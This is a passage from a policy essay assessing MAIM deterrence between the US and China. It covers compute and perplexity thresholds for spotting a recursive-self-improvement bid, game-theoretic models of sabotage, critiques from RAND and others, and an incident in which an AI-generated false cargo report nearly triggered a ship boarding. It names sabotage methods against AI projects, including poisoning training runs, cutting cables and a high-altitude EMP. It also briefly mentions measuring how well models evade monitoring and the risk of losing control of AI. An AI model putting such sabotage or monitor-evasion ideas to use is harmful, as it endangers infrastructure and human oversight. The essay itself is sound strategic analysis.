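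The extrapolation could easily be wrong. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) examines whether progress might slow because some algorithmic improvements do little except in very large training runs. One might save a tenth of the computing power in a small run and most of it in a large one, so AI researchers would find it hard to keep making progress without more chips. Davidson guesses that the effect is small but asks companies to publish data that would test this. Until they do, a foreign government can't calculate how long it has to act.

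### Computing power as a clue

Arnold's warning about watching the wrong things gained support in December 2026. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish attributed much of the recent growth in models' abilities to better algorithms and said outsiders had generally overestimated the computing power used to train Claude. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train.

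Regulators have used 10²⁶ operations as a threshold. McCandlish warned that it could miss some strong models, 凤凰网 reported. Anthropic had supported a California law with this threshold as a starting point, and since June it has recommended one a tenth as high. A rival that set its red line at 10²⁶ would have allowed most of the year's Claude models.

One commenter in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, took this as very bad news for any agreement that relies on counting computing power. Another, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic had spoken of most of its models, so its strongest ones might have needed more. A recursion would also need chips for thousands of artificial researchers and all their experiments, however few any single training run used. Satellites can still find the few places with that many chips. Computing power is a reasonable guide to who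 could attempt a recursion, but it is a poor way to tell whether they are attempting one.

### Perplexity as a threshold

OpenAI has proposed a more direct measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that AI developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it in shared safety standards. Labs would adopt common limits based partly on this number, and wait at each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough to go on. Pachocki had voluntary restraint in mind. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's leaders later promoted this restraint as limits on superintelligence. But critics of MAIM say it lacks an agreed number, so we can check whether perplexity meets Abecassis's conditions.

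A language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Perplexity measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives a probability *p*ᵢ to the token that really comes next at each of *N* positions, its log-perplexity, or loss, is

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ.

A lower loss means better prediction. A loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 37%, and 0.69 means about 50%. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that the loss of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 with GPT-3.5 to 0.91 with GPT-4, and then below 0.8. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

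Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as a limit. It doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches it to solve problems and write code. Developers can change the loss by altering how they train or test a model. And a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. The Japanese news site oaoage, in *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists the loss figures Kaplan used for OpenAI's models alongside a general index of capability.

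| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A red line at 0.88 would have forbidden GPT-4.5 and permitted o3, which scored 12 points higher. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss while their scores rose from 130 to 140. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Anyone tracking only perplexity would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that period.

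In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov compared publicly available reasoning models with the same perplexity to estimate how much progress a perplexity cap would miss. Ivanov found that they still improved about half as fast as the best such models overall, with a range of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading companies, a cap could at most about halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, especially since a cap would give companies a strong reason to look for improvements elsewhere. A lab can therefore keep moving towards superintelligence without crossing the line, so perplexity fails Abecassis's first condition.

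A numerical limit is easier for two governments to communicate than a definition of autonomy. But the number depends on the test text and on how a developer divides text into tokens, so a score of 0.75 at OpenAI may not mean the same thing as 0.75 at a Chinese lab. Both labs would have to run the same test and keep its text out of their training data. They also don't know what a model with a given score will be able to do. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level.

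A forbidden line defined by perplexity would help a rival least with monitoring. Satellite images can't show a model's loss, so a spy would need the developer's own measurements or the model itself, and a rival that had stolen the model would already have the system it feared.

Kaplan would combine several measures, including how well a model can evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. That speedup comes closest to what Hendrycks and colleagues want to forbid, but METR could only place it between 1.1 and 2.9. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. The company plans to let outside evaluators from several organizations check such figures inside the company. That would give the American public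 a better view of one American lab, but Chinese officials would have little reason to trust evaluators Anthropic had invited, and would probably go on spying.

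## Would sabotage stop a project without starting a war?

A government that has correctly identified a rival's bid for superintelligence still has to stop it. The last four of the seven conditions in MIRI's critique cover this step: capability, will, a loss that outweighs the gain, and a rival that responds to losses and gains.

### Delay and denial

Abecassis thinks sabotage would mostly delay a project. Developers monitor a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice damage before training ended, and they could return to a copy saved before the attack. Destroying most of the equipment would also be hard. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program, probably affected only about 11% of its potential targets. AI chips are spread across many buildings with different equipment and owners, and Abecassis expects operators to contain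 an attack before it reaches most of the chips. It would also be hard to hit enough targets with missiles or drones, and nobody could mistake such a strike for an accident.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), three RAND researchers, had made a similar objection eight days after *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared. Their paper, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argued that the threat behind MAIM was not credible. Mazarr later summarized the point by saying that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hundreds is a reasonable number if the aim is to cripple a national industry, but a recursion would need far fewer sites. The attacker would still have to keep watching the remaining sites, because a developer can rebuild a destroyed data center or move its training runs elsewhere,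 as Wildeford and Delaney point out.

Delay can matter more than Abecassis allows when the two countries are close. A tenfold recursion, as before, would stretch a six-month American lead to five years. If sabotage delayed the start of the recursion by three months, the lead would shrink to two and a half years, and a six-month delay would eliminate it. China could therefore protect itself without permanently stopping the American project, as long as it could delay that project until its own caught up.

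The United States could do the same to China, though. If each country delayed the other by six months, the gap between them would not change. Sabotage that only slows a recursion also has limited effect, because a project running at ten times the old pace would still run at 7.5 times the old pace after losing a quarter of its working time.

In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of the paper counted stealing a model's weights as a kind of maiming attack, since theft also narrows the gap between rivals. Theft breaks nothing, so it is less likely to start a war. But it doesn't reduce the risk of loss of control, because two states would then have the dangerous model instead of one.

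### How large the threat would have to be

A simple model shows how much depends on whether sabotage really ends a project. It adapts the earlier inequality for deterrence. Let *q* be the chance that sabotage succeeds, *V* the value of the prize, *C* the added cost to the racing state when sabotage succeeds, and *S* the value of restraint. The state races if

(1 − *q*)*V* − *qC* > *S*.

Deterrence therefore needs *q* to be above

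(*V* − *S*) / (*V* + *C*).

The numbers below are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| Prize *V* | Added cost *C* | Value of restraint *S* | Sabotage must succeed more often than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 40 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 40 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 40 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 500 | 49% |

Sabotage that works slightly more than half the time is enough to deter a project if the prize is worth 100, perhaps a few years of commercial advantage, but it has to work 94% of the time if the prize is worth 1,000, which is closer to what leaders might expect from lasting dominance. No intelligence agency could honestly promise a 94% success rate against a project it has never attacked before.

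Raising the added cost to 1,000 brings the requirement down to 48%. But a country can't lose as much from broken chips as world dominance is worth to it. Inflicting a loss that large would mean attacking its economy, armed forces or cities, which would be war. Abecassis expects MAIM to drift in this direction, as states find that threatening the AI project alone is too weak and start threatening targets unrelated to AI. That would turn MAIM from a strategy of denial into one of punishment, which is more likely to escalate.

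The rival also has to believe the larger threat. If it thinks there is only a 10% chance that successful sabotage will come with the wider attack, the expected added loss is 118, and sabotage again has to succeed about 86% of the time. The rival has reason to doubt the threat, because the war would also ruin the country making it.

Abecassis sees another reason why states might threaten broader targets. Hendrycks and colleagues want the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept inspections. But without inspections, a state doesn't know when to carry out the threat, so it can't easily use the threat to get them. The state could instead threaten targets it can already see, such as ordinary data centers or assets unrelated to AI, until the rival lets inspectors in. Abecassis compares this to blackmail and expects states to resist it.

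The model also overstates how well sabotage deters, because it assumes that a sabotaged project is worth nothing. If a delayed project could still bring a tenth of a prize of 1,000, even certain sabotage would leave the state with 100 − 20 = 80, twice the value of restraint, so the state would race whatever the odds of sabotage. This calculation expresses Abecassis's objection about delay, which is serious when the prize is very large.

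### The value of holding back

In the last row of the table, making restraint more attractive has almost the same effect as a threat of war. If holding back is worth 500 instead of 40, sabotage has to succeed only about half the time, and no state has to threaten another's cities. Abecassis recommends research on combining threats with such inducements, including credible assurances that the benefits of AI will be shared. The commitment problem applies here too, because a state that stays behind has to trust the leader to keep its promises.

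Rehman and colleagues put the value of restraint much lower. They argued that a state that halts its own AI development loses its program, so it ends up essentially as badly off as a state whose program a rival has sabotaged. In the model, this makes *S* equal to −*C*, so racing remains worthwhile unless sabotage is certain, however small the prize is.

This is too pessimistic about what MAIM requires. A state that gives up a recursion keeps its data centers, its researchers and its income from ordinary AI, all of which it may lose for a while in a maiming attack. But the argument becomes much stronger if the state expects its rival to race anyway, because restraint could then mean subjugation, which is worse than losing equipment. At *S* = −200, with a prize of 1,000 and an added cost of 20, even certain sabotage would not deter. So each country's restraint depends on its confidence that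 the other is also holding back, and a country that doubts it can sabotage its rival has a reason to race.

*Nuclear fallacy*, an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know that the technology is unsafe but fear each other's success more. A company wouldn't build a product with a 50% chance of exploding, but a government might if it thought the alternative was permanent defeat. In the model, danger reduces the value of winning, but fear of the rival can reduce the value of restraint even more.

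RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* studies this interaction with a series of games. Adding possible preemptive strikes, "wonder weapons", or repeated encounters between the players strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the situation less stable. Cooperation becomes possible once the games include shared dangers that accumulate, such as misuse and misaligned AI. These results count against a scheme that relies on preemption, though Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that loss of control is one of the shared dangers they want governments to notice.

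*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that MAIM doesn't settle into a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing its own choice alone. This is too strong as a general claim. If both states expect that racing will always provoke sabotage, and that sabotage will succeed often enough, neither gains by racing while the other holds back, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium. But when the prize is very large, that equilibrium may exist only if sabotage almost never fails, so the post is probably right about the cases that worry people most.

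### Leaders who don't follow the numbers

Leaders' caution could help MAIM. Abecassis notes that governments often avoid risks even when the average payoff favors taking them. To a cautious government, a prize ten times as large might seem only three times as good. In the second row of the table, that would lower the prize from 1,000 to 300 and the required success rate from 94% to 81%. The prospect of losing an enormous investment and provoking a crisis might then deter such a government.

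Leaders may, however, take unusual risks when they are frightened or ambitious, when voters or domestic rivals press them, or when they think a crisis is coming anyway. Uncertainty about how fast AI will progress and how well sabotage works could make them careful or lead them to assume the worst. Abecassis also doubts that either government is satisfied enough with the present balance to protect it. China wants to match or exceed the United States in science and technology, and Americans have reasons to want AI to defend Western values against a rising China.

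Deterrence is further complicated because private companies carry out American AI development. The government may let them continue toward superintelligence because intervening might spoil the country's chance of winning. Inaction then seems cautious, although the same officials would have to approve the next step if the government ran the project. A Chinese threat would have to frighten Washington enough to stop companies it doesn't run.

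Domestic politics could distort the US response to a Chinese threat. Wildeford and Delaney expect opponents to portray negotiating as weakness or giving in to blackmail, which might prevent a settlement the country needed. They also think antiwar feeling might push the United States into a settlement it should refuse.

### Willingness to strike

A state that could sabotage a project might not dare to. Wildeford and Delaney consider this the biggest weakness of MAIM's threats. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders would have to consider that possibility before disabling an American AI project, and a missile strike on a data center would be even more dangerous. They might choose to risk domination rather than nuclear war.

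Hendrycks and Khoja used the same kind of American threat to show that vague red lines can deter. If the threat keeps foreign governments from attacking the power grid, it may also keep them from attacking data centers. The threat is probably weaker there, because a data center that serves chatbots matters less to the public than the grid. But an administration that regarded AI as the key to national power could easily extend the threat to data centers.

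Doubts about capability make this worse. In the earlier example, China's position was worth 10 to its leaders if the United States got superintelligence, and 35 if they prevented this by sabotage. If war is worth −100 and sabotage always works, they should sabotage the project as long as the chance of war is below about 19%. If sabotage works half the time, and a failed attempt leaves them with −5, the limit drops to about 4%. A government that isn't sure its sabotage will work therefore has much less reason to risk a war, and its rival can figure this out too.

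The escalation ladder helps somewhat. Abecassis thinks small steps let a state show its determination gradually, until the other side takes it seriously. But the steps least likely to start a war, such as covert interference with a training run, probably also cause the shortest delays. A state that began with them might teach its rival how to recover.

Rehman and colleagues pointed out that a country that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could use it to prevent the attack. Its rival therefore has to strike early, when its evidence is poorest, and the country developing superintelligence has to hurry, which may mean deploying a system that its own engineers consider unsafe. Rehman and colleagues feared that constant mutual suspicion would produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

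### The comparison with mutual assured destruction

Wildeford and Delaney listed seven features that make nuclear deterrence work and argued that MAIM lacks four of them and may lack the other three. Some of their points build on the RAND commentary, so the two critiques are not fully independent. The last column below covers whether a scheme based on stopping projects in advance needs each feature.

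| What makes MAD work | Wildeford and Delaney on MAIM | Does preemptive sabotage need it? |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear launch is a clear red line | No equally clear line | Yes |
| Each side can see an attack coming | Projects may be hidden or hard to judge | Yes |
| The victim knows who attacked | AI could help attackers disguise themselves | For warnings and punishment, but not for denial |
| The ability to retaliate survives a first strike | Unclear | In another form: the means of sabotage must last until needed |
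| Retaliation almost certainly works | Unproven, since projects can move or recover | Yes |
| Weapons don't escape their owners' control | AI might | No, this is a reason to stop the project |
| Both sides understand the situation | Not yet | Yes |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics who compare MAIM with MAD are judging preemption by the standards of retaliation, although MAIM needs neither a surviving arsenal nor proof of who carried out the sabotage. They add that MAD has lasted even though its assumptions have been strained in several ways in practice, so a scheme doesn't have to meet every theoretical condition to be useful.

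This answers the point about retaliation and most of the point about attribution. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article similarly observed that sabotaging a rival's AI project doesn't generally stop the rival from sabotaging yours. But four of the seven features matter as much to preemption as to retaliation. Reliability may matter even more to preemption, because denial has to stop nearly every serious attempt, while a nuclear power can deter with weapons that might partly fail, since losing even a few cities is unbearable. The commenter agreed that doubts about visibility and reliability make MAIM less stable than MAD, but thought they weren't pressing while AI companies had terrible security and only a few frontier data centers.

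Mazarr turns the reply into a criticism. He argues that the nuclear peace depended on first strikes being futile, because the victim could always strike back, whereas MAIM makes a first strike the normal way to enforce the rules. If MAIM is preemption, as Hendrycks and Khoja insist, the Cold War offers little reassurance about it. Frelinger and Mueller, another of the critics at RAND, have since proposed making AI infrastructure more resilient instead, in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026).

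One advantage of MAIM over nuclear deterrence is that a single failure might mean only a damaged data center and an angry exchange between governments, whereas a single failure of nuclear deterrence could kill hundreds of millions of people. States can learn from the smaller kind of failure. Hendrycks and Khoja also need MAIM to work only for some years, and a temporary scheme can tolerate limited sabotage.

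### Dangers of the race and dangers of the doctrine

Hendrycks and Khoja blame the race to superintelligence, not MAIM, for the risk of escalation, as they do for the risk of false alarms. Rehman and colleagues called a threat to sabotage superintelligence development "unilateral and coercive", but Hendrycks and Khoja apply those words to the bid for dominance instead.

MAIM's defenders are right that a critic has to compare it with a realistic alternative. Objecting that MAIM could lead to war isn't enough if the race could too. A critic who expects that, without such a doctrine, governments would ignore each other's AI projects has to explain why.

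But the reply covers only the dangers that exist whatever policy a state adopts. A doctrine of sabotage adds others by giving states a reason to prepare attacks sooner, keep their own projects exposed, and treat commercial computing as a military target. Wildeford and Delaney observe that most governments now regard training an AI model as legitimate and firing missiles at a data center as unthinkable. MAIM requires that norm to change. If it changed but the accompanying inspections never arrived, the doctrine would probably have made the world more dangerous.

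Hendrycks and Khoja come close to admitting this. They write that escalation between rational states is "unavoidable" without cooperative measures, but also that the more minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaties. The two statements are compatible if steps short of a treaty, such as talks about red lines, count as cooperation. On that reading, though, the claim that MAIM reduces danger rests far more on cooperative measures than on sabotage.

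Their reply to the objection that a determined state would race anyway is stronger. Threats could still slow that state down, so MAIM could do some good without fully deterring anyone. In the model, a state that values superintelligence at 1,000 may be impossible to deter, while one that is unsure whether it is worth 100 or 1,000 might hold back. MAIM probably works best against governments that don't want superintelligence very badly, which are also the governments that least need deterring.

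### Exercises and simulations

Nobody has seen two great powers sabotage each other's superintelligence projects, so researchers have simulated it in tabletop exercises, in which participants play governments or companies and respond to events that a moderator describes. Abecassis drew on two such exercises, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027. The teams playing the United States and China commonly used covert sabotage against each other's AI projects. Both projects slowed down but continued, which produced a fairly stable pattern. He had not yet encountered a scenario in which spying, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development, though he cautioned that his sample was small.

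This is mixed evidence for MAIM. The players were willing to sabotage each other, as Hendrycks and colleagues predict, and their attacks did not always lead to general war. But the threat of sabotage didn't persuade them to stop their projects. The exercises are weaker evidence about whether real attacks would work, because the organizers decide what an attack achieves, either directly or through the rules they set. If the organizers underestimate sabotage, the players will conclude that it only delays a project.

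The players' choices are more informative than the results of their attacks. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), a RAND report, describes a series of exercises about the day after someone develops artificial general intelligence. Participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought the government had. Those who believed that the first country to develop the technology would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. In the model's terms, a larger prize makes a state harder to deter and its rival more eager to act, so leaders will most want to try sabotage when it is least likely to deter.

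Other exercises suggest that players rarely show restraint without help. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) found that developing advanced AI typically led to races between states or companies. Measures milder than sabotage can also escalate tensions. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes an exercise with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers, set in 2026. Within an hour the American team had blocked all chip exports to China. This gave China a stronger reason to seize Taiwan's chip factories, and the moderator announced that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan had become more likely.

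### A false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during its war with Iran, the United States came close to using force against a Chinese vessel because of a mistake by an AI system. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the incident for CNN on September 18 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. According to an intelligence report that circulated through the US military, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. The military began planning to intercept it.

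The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, which summarizes CNN's account, adds that armed personnel were planning to board the ship and that military aircraft were already in the air. The military called off the operation before it began, after someone discovered that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. CNN couldn't find out what the ship was carrying. One of its sources called the report "entirely false" and said it had "almost started a war".

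Accounts differ on how the error came to light. In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, an article in The Intercept, Biddle (2026) says that an analyst at US Special Operations Command generated the report with a language model. The Jerusalem Post credits an analyst at the command with discovering that AI had produced it. According to *“Entirely False” Cargo Identification* (Brittiney V, 2026), a newsletter article that campaigns against AI targeting, the analyst used AI again to format the conclusion as a standard intelligence report. If that is accurate, the format may explain why officers trusted the claim, since they would have assumed that experts had checked it.

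In this incident an AI tool misread a ship's cargo, so the case isn't direct evidence of how Washington or Beijing would interpret a suspicious data center. It does show that false intelligence can bring one nuclear power to the edge of using force against another's ship before anyone checks the source. Agencies that watch foreign AI projects will probably use similar tools to sort what they collect, and the tools' mistakes would be harder to catch. An agency that suspects a recursion inside a foreign data center usually can't inspect it the way a boarding party can open a container, and an attack might destroy the evidence that would have proved the agency wrong.

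The claim about nearly starting a war is one unnamed person's judgment, and boarding a ship doesn't always lead to war. Brittiney V, citing The Wall Street Journal, writes that American special forces boarded a vessel in the Indian Ocean in December 2025. They seized Chinese-made parts that officials believed were going to Iran's missile program and let the ship continue. China and the United States did not go to war over it, which gives some support to the idea that governments can tolerate limited uses of force. But taking parts from a ship at sea is much less provocative than damaging a data center on Chinese soil.

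In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja used American action against Iran's nuclear program as their analogy for preemption. By the following spring, the United States and Iran were at war. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but China and the United States do, so a government considering the same approach against either would face far greater danger.

Somebody examined the report in time to prevent the boarding. Officials might skip that kind of check if they believed, as the more aggressive participants in RAND's exercises did, that a rival was about to gain a permanent advantage. A hotline to Beijing would be little help if nobody in Washington had yet realized there was anything to ask.

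## Hawkish responses and the case for hardening data centers

Hawks who took an interest in *Superintelligence Strategy* mostly kept the parts they already agreed with and left out mutual vulnerability. Wildeford and Delaney recommend similar nonproliferation and competitiveness measures to the US government through their own institute, but think MAIM needs significant refinement. They also set out much of the hawkish case against MAIM without fully endorsing it.

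Anthropic's plan does not rely on threats of sabotage. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) quotes the company's forecast that tighter export controls could give the United States about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. That advantage would be worth much less if China could disable American data centers whenever it felt threatened.

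Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration national security official now at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, comes closest to endorsing sabotage as American policy. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* that Stokes writes that a state that has fallen behind could sabotage the leader's systems through infiltration or cyberattack, and that a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Stokes has also said that the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence would justify such steps.

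The headline makes Stokes sound more eager to bomb than these statements do. Wilkins also writes that Stokes assumes artificial general intelligence is inevitable, whereas CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) takes no position on whether or when it will arrive. Stokes wants the United States to prepare in case China develops it first. Hawks object to the other half of MAIM, which would require the United States to leave its own projects open to Chinese sabotage.

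### A Chinese veto

The hawks' main objection is that mutual vulnerability would give Beijing a veto over American AI, because China could disable any project it considered dangerous. Chinese leaders may also have reasons to stop a project that have nothing to do with safety. They could accuse a project of recursion when their real concern was that it would take business from Chinese companies, and a vague red line would make the accusation hard to disprove.

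A working veto would also preserve the present balance of power. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the United States would lose the chance to use AI to make the world order more liberal and democratic, and that it may not want to stop seeking dominance. Hawks who expect the Chinese Communist Party to use AI to entrench its rule see a shared future as leaving a great many people under that rule.

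Another worry is that backing down would invite blackmail, as well as make Washington look weak at home. If Washington halted a recursion because China had corrupted several training runs, Beijing would learn that attacking data centers works and might try it again to get export controls lifted. Delaney thinks Washington could avoid appearing to surrender by saying it had slowed down over its own safety concerns. That might satisfy voters, but Chinese officials would know the real reason.

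MAIM's defenders can reply that the United States would have the same veto over China, and that China's ability to sabotage American projects exists whether or not Washington accepts it. Both points are true. But a veto is worth less to the country that expects to win the race. Suppose a hawk values an American victory at 100, a Chinese victory at −200 and a standoff at 0. If the United States has a 70% chance of winning, the race is worth

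0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = 10,

which is slightly better than the standoff. With a 60% chance, the race is worth −20 and the hawk should prefer the standoff.

The risk of losing control matters even more. If that outcome is also worth −200, a hawk who gives the United States a 70% chance of winning should prefer the standoff once the risk of losing control exceeds about 5%. For a hawk who is 90% sure of an American victory, the threshold is about 26%. Anyone who thinks loss of control is about 50% likely should choose the standoff at either level of confidence. These invented numbers leave out war, which either course could cause, but they suggest that the disagreement over a Chinese veto is largely about how safe the race is and how likely the United States is to win it.

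### Harden, conceal and retaliate

Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative that would deny China the veto. The United States would harden its AI projects against attack, make their progress hard for China to judge, and commit itself in advance to massive retaliation for sabotage. They call this strategy risky, but it keeps open the possibility of a decisive American victory, and they don't consider it obviously riskier than a version of MAIM in which the two governments have not coordinated on red lines and escalation.

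Delaney lists similar measures for people who would rather see the United States race than accept MAIM. He would add distributed training, which spreads the work over many sites so that no single attack can stop it.

Hardening data centers protects the buildings better than the AI projects that depend on them. Thick concrete would not stop some of the possible attacks Delaney lists, such as paying American criminals to cut fiber-optic cables or damage connections to the power grid, or assassinating leading AI researchers. China could also insert malicious code into a training run, or merely claim that it had. The United States might then hesitate to trust its own model with the military work that a decisive advantage would require.

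If milder attacks stopped working, a desperate government might consider worse ones. The most extreme case Delaney discusses is a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere. Its electromagnetic pulse would damage power grids and electronics across much of the United States and could set AI development back by years. The country probably couldn't intercept every missile. Such an attack is unlikely, but a strategy that defeats only cyberattacks removes the attacker's least dangerous option.

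Hardening is also slow, and an American lab with a six-month lead could spend the whole lead on construction.

Concealment makes false alarms more likely, because Chinese analysts who can't see what a project is doing may assume the worst. It also undermines the case for hardening as a deterrent, since defenses discourage an attack only if the attacker knows about them. To deter an attack and still keep the work secret, the United States would have to publicize its bunkers while hiding what was happening inside them, which Beijing would find especially alarming.

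Threatening massive retaliation for small attacks is hard to make credible. A president might bomb Chinese bases after a missile strike on Texas, but would be unlikely to do so after someone tampered with a training run, especially if engineers weren't sure it was sabotage. China could keep its attacks below the level it thought would provoke a response. If the United States threatened to retaliate for every attack, it would have to either go to war over damaged software or fail to carry out its threat after each incident.

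Delaney also recommends persuading China that the United States does not plan to crush it. That would help a great deal, since fear of being crushed is the main reason China would attack. But reassuring China would be difficult while the United States was also hiding from it and threatening it with massive retaliation, and China would probably believe only the threat.

### What Schmidt and Wang did next

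Neither of Hendrycks's co-authors spent the following year campaigning for mutual vulnerability. In June 2025, Schmidt repeated his scenario about data center bombing at the AI+ Expo, a Washington event run by a nonprofit that he chairs and largely funds. The event's official aim was to strengthen American and allied competitiveness. Goldman (2025) reports in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt's AI Expo serves up visions of war* that Schmidt also described the armed forces he would build from scratch, with one layer of drones to watch the battlefield and another to bomb whatever the first found. He wanted some government money to go to drone makers.

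Schmidt also launched Bolt Data & Energy to develop power and data center campuses in West Texas, according to Blum (2026). The location fits MAIM's recommendation to build data centers far from cities. But in Schmidt's own scenario, a frightened rival would attack such campuses, so he now has a financial reason to want them protected.

In March 2026, The Singju Post (2026) published a transcript of a talk Schmidt gave at the Abundance Summit, a gathering of technology enthusiasts. He said he wanted the United States to do "whatever it takes" to win the AI race, and that he was "not suggesting slowing anything down". He called China a competitor, not an enemy. He also described a company that switches on a million AI research agents, limited only by its electricity supply, and said many people in San Francisco expected this to lead to superintelligence within two or three years. *Superintelligence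 Strategy* proposed that states deter almost exactly this kind of recursion, but Schmidt did not mention deterring it.

Schmidt had not necessarily changed his mind. MAIM lets the United States compete hard in everything short of recursive self-improvement, and he said that real recursive self-improvement did not work yet. But he also said that no government or company could stop or control AI's progress, which, taken literally, would mean that sabotage couldn't stop it either. He expected cooperation with China to follow a disaster, such as a biological attack carried out with AI, that frightened both governments into meeting. He stressed that this was a prediction and not a wish. His prediction gave no role to the threat of sabotage, which in 2025 was supposed to get the two sides to negotiate.

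In June 2025, Meta agreed to pay about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI and hired Wang to lead its new superintelligence lab. MAIM doesn't forbid American companies from building advanced AI, but the threat of sabotage is supposed to restrain the heads of such labs, and Wang has a strong professional interest in Meta's projects not being disrupted.

The two men went on promoting the part of the strategy that both already supported, American competitiveness. This is a reason to doubt that their signatures showed hawks accepting the paper's trade-offs, though it doesn't refute the paper's argument.

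### Policy in Washington

American policy has adopted the competitive part of the strategy and largely contradicted the rest. A January 2025 executive order made it national policy to sustain and enhance American dominance in AI. The administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, called for military and intelligence data centers that could resist attack by the most capable foreign states. Hendrycks, by contrast, had advised American companies against trying to make their security strong enough to withstand a superpower.

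The language of dominance continued in 2026. The National AI Legislative Framework, which the White House published in March, refers to a "national strategy to achieve global AI dominance". In it, the White House asks Congress to stop states from regulating AI development and not to create a new federal regulator. In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to build an "AI-first" fighting force. The passages Ferguson quotes from these documents contain no threat to sabotage a foreign project and no offer to leave an American one exposed.

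MAIM also requires a government that can hold back its own companies. In May 2026, President Trump postponed an order on reviewing advanced models because he didn't want anything to get in the way of the American lead over China. The weaker version he signed on June 2 calls for some companies to voluntarily submit powerful models for review 30 days before release. A lab could run an entire recursion before releasing anything, so the order would do little to prevent one.

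These documents would not reveal any secret plans for sabotage, but Beijing can read in them that the United States intends to dominate. Ferguson thinks China's fear of this is rational and that China may be considering a preemptive move. Washington has therefore created much of the fear that descriptive MAIM depends on, without the limits and reassurances that were supposed to keep the standoff stable.

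### RAND's alternatives

Two proposals from RAND would harden AI infrastructure without trying to win the AI race, and neither is simply hawkish. Mazarr wants the United States to keep up its investment in AI, as hawks do, but also to promise not to attack China's AI projects. Frelinger and Mueller say their strategy is meant neither to win the race nor to slow it down.

Under Mazarr's proposal, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally commit not to preempt each other's AI progress. Washington would make this part of its military doctrine, be open about its posture, and avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggested it meant to subjugate anyone. The two governments could also cooperate on shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Mazarr accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be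 enough, so he treats these commitments as a base for further measures.

The United States would learn as much as possible about foreign AI programs, and about accidents and misuse anywhere. Mazarr thinks this will become more important than gathering intelligence on rival militaries. Continued investment would keep the country from falling so far behind that its leaders were tempted to do something desperate.

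The plan centers on resilience. Part of this is hiding, dispersing, hardening and actively defending AI infrastructure, with enough spare capacity to survive an attack. The rest would help society cope with AI's dangers generally, through better cybersecurity, protected power and water systems, practice at working with damaged equipment, and research on keeping AI under control. Mazarr expects power to shift gradually, so he worries more about a long series of accidents and attacks than about one decisive moment.

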